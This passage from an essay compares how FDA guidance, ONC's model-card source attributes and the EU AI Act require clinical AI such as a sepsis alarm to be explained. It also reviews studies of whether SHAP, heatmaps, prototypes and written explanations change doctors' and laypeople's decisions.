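None of this helps the company with its sepsis alarm. The FDA holds that professionals facing urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to over-rely on automation. In 2022 urgency disqualified software under both the third and fourth criteria. It now does so only under the fourth, but the practical result is the same. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of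 a device.

The company could instead sell a version that estimates a patient's chance of sepsis in the 90 days after a planned operation. This resembles another of the FDA's examples, a program that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The agency would probably leave such a score alone if the surgeon could review its basis. It has not said exactly when a prediction becomes too urgent to leave alone, but a prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours is too urgent.

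### The source attributes, until 28 December 2026

The second American regime is a certification programme for electronic health record software, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). It is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. When it proposed the latest changes, ONC (2025) cited a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system.

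Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. ONC also calls the set a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as one whose algorithm derives relationships from training or example data. That definition covers the sepsis alarm, whether or not the alarm is also a medical device. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the disclosure rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

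The 31 attributes cover the tool's developer and funder; its intended use, patients and users; its known risks and limits; its training data and inputs; its validation and performance; and the plans for monitoring and updating it. They don't include the type of algorithm, so a company could fill in all of them without revealing whether its model is a random forest or a neural network.

ONC proposed withdrawing the model card requirement at the end of 2025 and did so in October 2026. The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication, apart from a few provisions with a later date, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their tools both lapse on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about medicine and AI. ONC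 went ahead with this withdrawal even though it dropped much of its original plan, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had wanted to remove, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed its removal. The California Attorney General (2026) had compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside.

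Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision tools fall outside device review, so only the discrimination rule will apply to them. This somewhat overstates the gap. These tools are usually exempt because a professional can examine the basis for their recommendations, so their makers still have a reason to disclose inputs, data and test results. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital that wants to be sure of getting this information will have to require it in the contract.

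### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, and the sepsis alarm would almost certainly be one of them. Unlike the FDA's exemption, the Act doesn't let a company get a lighter review by disclosing information, so the alarm would need both disclosure and full review.

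Article 13 concerns what the company must tell the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which here is the hospital. The company must design the alarm so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear instructions for use. The instructions must include the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the company measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger health. They must also cover, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of patients, the required inputs, and the training and test data, and, "where applicable", any features that help explain an output.

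This list includes little about how the model works. The general logic of the algorithms and the main design choices go in a separate technical file, which the company prepares for the authorities and the bodies that assess its product. So under the Act, an inspector might learn that the alarm uses gradient-boosted trees even if the doctor is never told.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Articles 13 and 14 don't specify a heatmap,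 a feature attribution or any other kind of case-level explanation.

Neither article applies to the alarm yet. Under the 2024 text, they were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The agreed date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, is 2 December 2027.

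### What the doctor would see

The table applies each set of rules to the company's products. The FDA column describes the slower surgical score, because the alarm can't qualify for the exemption.

| Fact about the model | FDA guidance (surgical score) | Source attributes (alarm, until 28 December 2026) | AI Act (alarm, from August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: gradient-boosted trees | General approach only | Not included | In the technical file, not required in the instructions |
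| Inputs: 30 values from the record | Yes, with quality requirements | Partly, including use of details such as age and race | When appropriate |
| Training data: three city hospitals | Yes | Yes | When appropriate |
| Test results: 75% of cases caught, one alarm in six correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known failure: patients on immune-suppressing drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This patient: lactate missing | Yes | Not included | Depends on the design |

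If the alarm sounds in an American hospital before 28 December, the doctor can open the source attributes and learn that five alarms in six are false, and that the absence of an alarm means little for a patient on immune-suppressing drugs. If she works in a small rural hospital, she may worry that all the training data came from cities, but she still won't know which alarms to doubt. Knowing that the model consists of decision trees wouldn't help her with any of this.

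The missing lactate is the only fact in the table specific to tonight's patient. Once the clinician knows about it, she can ring the laboratory before deciding how much weight to give the alarm. Of the three regimes, only the FDA's guidance explicitly calls for this kind of warning, and it does so for software that isn't meant for urgent decisions. The FDA could still require such a warning when it reviews the alarm as a device, but that would depend on the review, not the disclosure list.

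### Whether anyone reads the labels

Model cards are older than the laws that refer to them. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents describing a trained model's intended uses, its data and its performance for different groups of people. Mark Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). Their label fits on one page and, like a drug leaflet, includes directions and warnings. Their example label, for a sepsis model, gives the model's type in a single line. The paper presents a design but does not test whether doctors who read the label make better decisions.

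There is very little research of that second kind. ONC's statement that clinicians rarely opened the cards is the most direct claim about their use, but Nonalgorithmic reports it without figures. ONC's proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement was about a year old at that point, which left little time to demonstrate clinical utility.

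Even if the claim is correct, it is a poor test of the cards. Most of the 31 attributes describe the model as a whole, so a doctor has no reason to reread them for each patient. A fairer test would be whether doctors had read the card before using the tool, and whether hospital committees had ever rejected or restricted a tool because of its card.

The remaining rules also require little proof that disclosure works. The AI Act requires instructions that deployers can understand, and the FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. A company could run a simple experiment by giving some doctors a card that warns of a serious weakness, such as the one in patients on immune-suppressing drugs, and giving others a card that omits the warning. If both groups treated those patients the same way, the warning would have satisfied the regulator without changing any doctor's decision.

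## Explaining a single prediction

A warning that a patient's lactate value is missing gives the doctor a reason to doubt that particular alarm, and she can act on it without knowing how the model works. Most case-level explanations go further and try to explain the prediction itself. Doctors mostly like these explanations, but it is much less clear whether they lead to better decisions, partly because many studies measured only whether doctors followed the model.

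### How a feature attribution divides a prediction

Suppose a hospital has a model that uses two inputs, a patient's haemoglobin and the expected length of the operation, to estimate the chance of heavy bleeding during surgery. Its average prediction, the baseline, is 10%. For a patient with low haemoglobin and a long expected operation, it predicts 60%, and the surgeon wants to know how much of the 50-point rise comes from each input.

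One way to find out how much each input contributes is to reveal the inputs to the model one at a time. Revealing only the low haemoglobin raises the prediction from 10% to 30%, and revealing only the long operation raises it from 10% to 20%. Those increases total 30 points, but revealing both inputs adds 50. The extra 20 points appear only when the patient has both problems, so a method that gives each input a share has to divide them between the two.

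SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applying the rule to a prediction means revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

| Order | Low haemoglobin adds | Long operation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
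| Operation first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The low haemoglobin gets 30 points and the long operation gets 20, which together make up the 50-point rise. For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those inputs. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs this fraction is always a half, so the share for haemoglobin is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20), or 30.

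The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. An input that never changes the prediction gets zero, and two inputs that always have the same effect get the same share.

The number of predictions needed doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four predictions, but a model with 30, like the sepsis alarm, would need more than a billion. Software therefore samples some of the orders or uses a shortcut for decision trees. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The shares therefore depend on which patients it uses.

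*Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* applied SHAP to models of recovery after a stroke. It explains that clinicians want a list of the inputs that influenced the model most so they can compare those inputs with the ones they would have considered themselves.

### What the shares leave out

If the patient's haemoglobin were typical, the model would predict a risk of about 20%, which is 40 points lower. A surgeon who sees 30 points next to haemoglobin might suppose that correcting it would lower the risk by only 30. The 30 points are an average over the different orders in which the patient's details can be added to the model, including one in which haemoglobin is added before the long operation. But this patient is having the long operation either way.

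Even the 40 points are only a change in the prediction. Patients with low haemoglobin may bleed more because many of them are already seriously ill, in which case a transfusion would correct the laboratory value without treating the illness. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and big data for precision regenerative medicine in knee osteoarthritis*, recommends SHAP and similar methods to help clinicians understand a prediction, but cautions that interpretability does not prove causality. The cardiologist in Haas and colleagues' interviews who feared an unnecessary transfusion had noticed the same problem.

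The shares also don't show whether the prediction is right. If only 150 of 1,000 earlier patients like this one had bled heavily, the model's 60% would be far too high, but the SHAP shares would still be 30 and 20 points.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP on a model that predicts whether a patient with Covid-19 needs to go into hospital. To check faithfulness, they compared the answer implied by each explanation with the model's own answer, and the two matched in all 50 cases. They had chosen the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them.

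A feature attribution can still expose some errors. If a nurse typed a haemoglobin of 7 instead of 12, the long bar beside haemoglobin might prompt the surgeon to check the record. An attribution is less useful for facts the model never received. If the patient takes a blood thinner and the model has no input for that, the surgeon has to notice that the chart has no bar for it. A list of the model's inputs, read once before using the model, would also show that blood thinners are missing.

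### Whether attributions change doctors' decisions

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, tested three ways of presenting a model's advice to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each display came with six written cases, and the doctors made a decision before and after seeing the advice. Usability was scored from 0 to 100 on a standard ten-question survey.

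| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, all doctors | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Weight of advice, emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

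Across all 63 doctors, the weight of advice averaged about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The faculty, the most senior group, changed most, moving a third of the way to the model's recommendation when they saw only the result and almost three-quarters of the way with the fullest display. But there were only 11 of them, so the exact figures could easily differ in another hospital.

The surgical departments were an exception. Their scores on a trust questionnaire rose by nearly a quarter between the least detailed display and the most detailed, much like everyone else's. But their weight of advice, which measures how much they relied on the model, rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

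Hur and colleagues conclude that a clinical explanation makes doctors more willing to accept advice, and their figures support this. But the study measured only acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. It did not check doctors' decisions against correct answers, so it does not show whether the explanation improved their judgement.

The clinical interpretation may bring its extra gain partly because SHAP is hard to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review of hospital staff's opinions, found that decimals, negative values and figures that don't sum to 100% confused them. A SHAP chart can easily contain all three. In the bleeding example, the shares sum to 50, and an input that lowered the risk would have a negative share.

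An earlier experiment found that adding an explanation to an AI recommendation did not increase its influence on doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor treated 16 patients on a computer. For some patients they saw only the record, and for others they also saw what fellow doctors had prescribed, a dose recommended by an AI system, or that dose with a simple account of which inputs mattered most.

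The researchers compared each prescription with what doctors gave the same patient when they had only the record. The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on each case, 79 seconds without the explanation and 83 with it.

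On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.0 on average and the other doctors at 2.2. Several commented that the inputs listed as important didn't seem physiologically plausible. The ratings were unrelated to whether a doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to it, or that the explanation was too basic. Like the blood-product study, this one measures influence rather than correctness, because experts don't agree on the best dose for a patient with sepsis.

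A smaller study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), did compare clinicians' insulin doses with those chosen by a panel of experts. Eight clinicians worked on the records of 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with both the dose and an explanation. Their accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

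In Bergomi and colleagues' study, ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the model's predictions on average, although half of the predictions were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. They saw SHAP and two other kinds of explanation for each patient, and preferred SHAP for its simplicity. However, nobody judged the cases without seeing explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high rate of agreement. Each clinician saw the correct predictions first, which could have built up trust. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of the hospital's decisions may have been mistaken.

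The value of a feature attribution also depends on whether the reader knows what the inputs mean. Between 2022 and 2024, 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy looked at a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient with early cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome that can accompany lung cancer. The tool, still under development, works from PET-CT scans. Seven of the clinicians had called an explanation essential, but only a minority, the specialists in nuclear medicine, thought they could make meaningful use of the listed inputs, while the doctors who treat such patients could not. One clinician wanted to see the reasons so as to check whether a wrongly entered weight had set off the alert.

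### Heatmaps and comparisons with earlier images

A single pixel's contribution to a prediction would mean little to a radiologist, so explanations of image models usually highlight regions. To make the simplest heatmap, software calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

A common alternative, Grad-CAM, uses the small images that a convolutional network produces in its last round of filtering, each of which highlights one kind of pattern. The software calculates how strongly each small image affects the score for the diagnosis, then adds the images together, weighted by those effects. It discards the negative values and stretches the result over the original picture as a heatmap. Because the small images are coarse, the heatmap usually shows blurred patches instead of sharp outlines.

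A heatmap shows where the model was sensitive, but not what it detected there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can mislead. Suppose the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist finds an irregular patch of pigment there and concludes that the model responded to it. But the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. If the model had learned that these often appear in pictures of melanomas and responded to them instead, the heatmap would look the same.

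Chanda and colleagues built a system that looks for recognised signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It learned to detect these signs from 3,611 images labelled by fourteen dermatologists, and it diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two. It then lists the signs in words and outlines the regions that mattered most for each. The system was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% against 80%).

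A prototype model, such as the one Nicolson and colleagues tested on fetal scans, compares a new image with earlier ones as part of calculating its prediction, whereas a heatmap is usually added to a finished model. A sonographer can see that the model matched the head she is scanning to a 30-week head from the training data. She may still disagree with the match, since the network can use features that a person would ignore.

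### What clinicians did with them

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, ten clinicians estimated fetal age with an average error of 23.5 days without the model. The error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates and to 14.3 days when they also saw the prototypes. The improvement from the estimates was clear, but the further improvement from the prototypes could easily be chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians could have reduced their error further mainly by following it more closely.

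Individual participants differed widely from the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of the scans without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%. Some participants became more accurate and others became less accurate. Afterwards, one clinician described the explanations as "very confusing", and another said they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

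Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved, whereas in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, ratings of usefulness were unrelated to behaviour. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that some experts can tell whether an explanation is helping them. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

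A much larger experiment in 2022 compared prototypes with marked regions. Each of 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant that was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's.

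When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether or not it was correct. So the boxes seem to have encouraged quick agreement, which helped because the assistant was usually right. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none.

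The benefit of the boxes also depended on the reader. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the assistant reported low confidence, while the other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence.

Chanda and colleagues compared explained and unexplained AI advice on diagnosing melanoma, with 116 clinicians. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the system's diagnoses and 73.2% with explanations added. The gain from adding explanations could be chance, and 34 clinicians got worse while 52 improved. Trust in the system's decisions nevertheless rose by 17.5%, and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%. With explanations, they also agreed with more of the system's mistakes,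 67.9% compared with 63%, although that increase could also be chance.

Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained more from the explanations than from the diagnoses alone. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations help beginners most, but the correlation with experience was weak.

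Two studies found clearer gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who received explanations with the advice reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who received advice alone.

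Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that the group without explanations correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays, compared with about 77% for the group with explanations.

The task may explain why this result is better than most. If an explanation points to a spot on an X-ray, a radiologist can check whether the spot contains a lesion. She can't check the age of a fetus this way, because no part of the image contains the answer. But physicians in the 2022 experiment could also have checked the boxes, and they still misdiagnosed three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong.

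In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of explanation formats. They showed 153 primary care physicians pictures of skin diseases with a model's diagnosis, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, a large language model. The paragraph was in one respect the least faithful format, because GPT-4V was explaining another network's diagnosis and could give a good medical argument that had played no part in that network's calculation.

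Without help, the physicians got their first diagnosis right 11.5% of the time. Showing them the model's diagnosis alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and showing the diagnosis with a written explanation raised it by about 18. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a news report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 version of the study, however, the difference between the two formats could have been due to chance.

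Xu and colleagues also call the physicians resilient, because wrong advice hardly reduced their accuracy in any format. This is limited evidence of resilience, since their accuracy started near 11.5% and had little room to fall. The physicians also failed to use much of the good advice. The model was right about 79% of the time, but their first diagnosis, with its help, was right only about a third of the time. Some may have listed the model's suggestion second or third. If any of their three answers counts, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%.

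The same researchers asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, an easier task with more room for harm. Predictions with written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Predictions alone raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Laypeople followed the model more when it came with a fluent paragraph, whether the model was right or wrong.

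### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

Different methods can give different reasons for the same prediction without any of them being wrong. For the bleeding model, a program could report what each input adds to the baseline on its own, instead of averaging over orders. It could also start from the full prediction of 60% and remove one input at a time, which is called occlusion. Or it could use Shapley's rule but compare the patient only with others who face long operations. Their average prediction is 20%, and a long operation doesn't set this patient apart from them.

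| Method | Low haemoglobin | Long operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input added to the baseline | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Each input removed from the full prediction | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Shapley's rule, compared with all patients | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shapley's rule, compared with patients facing long operations | 40 | 0 | 40 |

All four rows correctly describe the same model and patient. A surgeon who saw only the last row would think the length of the operation didn't matter.

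Other methods introduce their own approximations. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simpler formula to the results. Choosing different copies can change the explanation. One of the tools in Bergomi and colleagues' study fits a small decision tree to cases similar to the patient's and turns it into an if-then rule. In two of the 50 cases, the tree's prediction differed from that of the model it was meant to explain.

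People may prefer one explanation method to another largely because of its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion as explanations of a tool that estimates cancer risk. The participants, who were laypeople and medical students, not practising doctors, found occlusion easier to understand and trusted it more. But most of this preference seems to have come from the difference between occlusion presented as text and SHAP presented as a chart, so they may have preferred text to charts.

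In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked what clinicians do when two explanation methods disagree. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient's condition will worsen. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main reasons for the alert according to each method. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm at the top, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

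The clinicians were not greatly troubled, because they regarded an alert as a reason to examine the patient and would do that whichever list was correct. Some pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same decision. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But a few worried that ambiguous reasons might leave them less certain than before.

This is a sensible way to treat an alert that calls for a bedside check, but it would be less safe if the explanation were meant to justify a drug or an operation. Rahman and colleagues also showed only correct alerts, because they wanted to see whether imperfect explanations would make clinicians dismiss good predictions. The clinicians' tolerance depended on the alerts being accurate, which nobody on a real ward knows in advance. If two methods give different explanations for a false alert, a doctor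 might take the difference as a warning or choose the explanation that fits her own opinion. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said that agreement with their own thinking increased their trust, which suggests that the second reaction would be common.

### Reviews of explanation and trust

The reviews mostly report that explanations increase trust, but not always. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, includes seven studies of medical images. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

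A count like this gives equal weight to very different kinds of evidence. In one study, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results more understandable were also more inclined to trust it. These two opinions could be linked simply because people who like a product rate everything about it highly. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. Neither result shows whether the doctors trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

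*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations with clinicians whose results vary a good deal. Clinicians who tested a model for predicting a blood-clotting disorder trusted it just as much without an explanation, and found the most detailed of three versions too complex. When 24 intensive-care clinicians were given sepsis treatment advice with SHAP explanations, some ignored the advice, some considered it, some negotiated with it and some relied on it, so an average trust score would describe few of them.

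*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review from December 2025, discusses ten studies of explanations. Many of them report that physicians trust a system more when it provides explanations. In a study of a psychiatric tool, one physician said doctors felt comfortable with it because they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. Two other studies in the review found that explanations matter most when the AI and the clinician disagree. Those are the cases in which advice can change a decision, and a doctor who has never been surprised by a tool has had no practice handling them.

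## When more detail makes decisions worse

Reading an explanation takes time and attention that a doctor could spend on the patient. Studies that measure only whether doctors like an explanation don't capture this. A few experiments have added detail in steps, and in some of them people made worse decisions when they had more. An extra chart may therefore do harm, which a developer could easily overlook.

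### How overload could work

Adding accurate detail can make a screen less useful. Suppose the sepsis alarm sounds and the doctor has two minutes to decide what to do. The screen shows the alarm and a note that the patient's lactate is missing, so she rings the laboratory. The company then adds a SHAP chart with a bar for each of the 30 inputs, and a paragraph on gradient-boosted trees. At two seconds a bar, the chart alone takes her a minute to read. She may not get to the note about lactate, or she may forget it while working out why one of the bars is negative.

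Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, most often NASA-TLX, which asks people to rate factors such as how mentally demanding and how rushed the task was. These ratings can miss information overload, because a doctor who never noticed a line about lactate has no reason to report that she had too much to read.

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, put the idea into a formula:

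decision quality = Q × I × e^(−βI²)

Here I is the amount of information, Q sets the scale, and β controls how quickly overload sets in. When I is small, quality rises almost in proportion to it. Quality peaks when I is 1 ÷ √(2β), and at twice that amount it has fallen to 45% of the peak. The formula states the idea clearly but isn't evidence for it, because Margondai and Mouloua chose the shape of the curve and tested it only in simulations. A simulation built on a curve that falls will always show that too much information hurts.

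Detail could also do harm by persuading people to accept a model's answer, whether or not it is right. This would have different effects from overload. If the doctor is overloaded, pointing out the fact she missed should solve the problem. But if the detail persuades her, she should also follow the model more closely in ordinary cases.

### Pricing apartments with the weights on show

The best-known evidence comes from laypeople. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. The participants used a model to help estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

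Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Its rounded predictions were the same in every version for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented it. With two inputs, the visible formula was:

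price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. One group had no model.

People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, so the formula did teach them how the model worked. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's results typically vary, and researchers often call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.8 large).

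Seeing the model's weights did not help people judge when to follow it. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who used a model with two visible weights stayed no closer to its price than people who used one with eight hidden weights. Staying closer would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

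The group that saw all eight weights did worst. Its average error on ordinary apartments was about 0.2 standard deviations higher than that of the other groups with a model, and about 0.45 higher when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth of the size. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

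The twelfth apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment, so it has no true price, but people without a model estimated a lower one, and a buyer seems unlikely to pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms.

Everyone who saw the model's price gave a higher estimate than the people without a model. Those who could also see the weights stayed closest to the model's price. The difference averaged about $37,000 in the first experiment, only about 2.5% of the model's price, and about 4.5% in the second. For a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no clear difference in how closely people followed the model.

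The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's inflated price for one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartments when they could see its weights.

| Experiment | Size of apartment | Extra pull towards the model's price (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 726 sq ft | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices cut to a tenth | 726 sq ft | 0.34 |
| 3: Own estimate first | 726 sq ft | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning | 726 sq ft | 0.37 |
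| 4: No warning | 350 sq ft | 0.35 |
| 4: Warning about the layout | 726 sq ft | 0.00 |
| 4: Warning about the layout | 350 sq ft | 0.16 |

### Why a warning helped

Anchoring on an earlier guess can't fully explain the harm in the first two experiments. In those experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess about the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had guessed high and may have stuck near that number, while those who didn't know them seem to have expected the model to allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low. In the fourth experiment, 800 people gave estimates without first guessing the model's prediction, and the harm was at least as large as before.

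In the same experiment, half the participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. The message moved people's estimates away from the model's price by about a third of a standard deviation. For the larger apartment, it also removed the harm from showing the model's weights. For the smaller one, the harm fell by about half, but that reduction could easily be due to chance.

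Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the model's details distracted people from the odd layout. The results fit this explanation better than persuasion, since the two-input formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. But the message did more than direct attention. It practically told people to mark the price down, which could have closed the gap between the groups whatever had caused it. The formula was also only two weights and a subtraction, which is not much information. Perhaps it made people think about bathrooms and floor area rather than the number of bedrooms, which revealed the problem but wasn't in the formula.

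In other tasks, longer explanations do seem to persuade people. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 laypeople to classify news articles as left, centre or right, then showed them a language model's label with a brief or a detailed explanation. Participants who saw the detailed version had about three times the odds of changing their answer. But the two groups saw different labels for some articles, and an article's political leaning is partly a matter of opinion.

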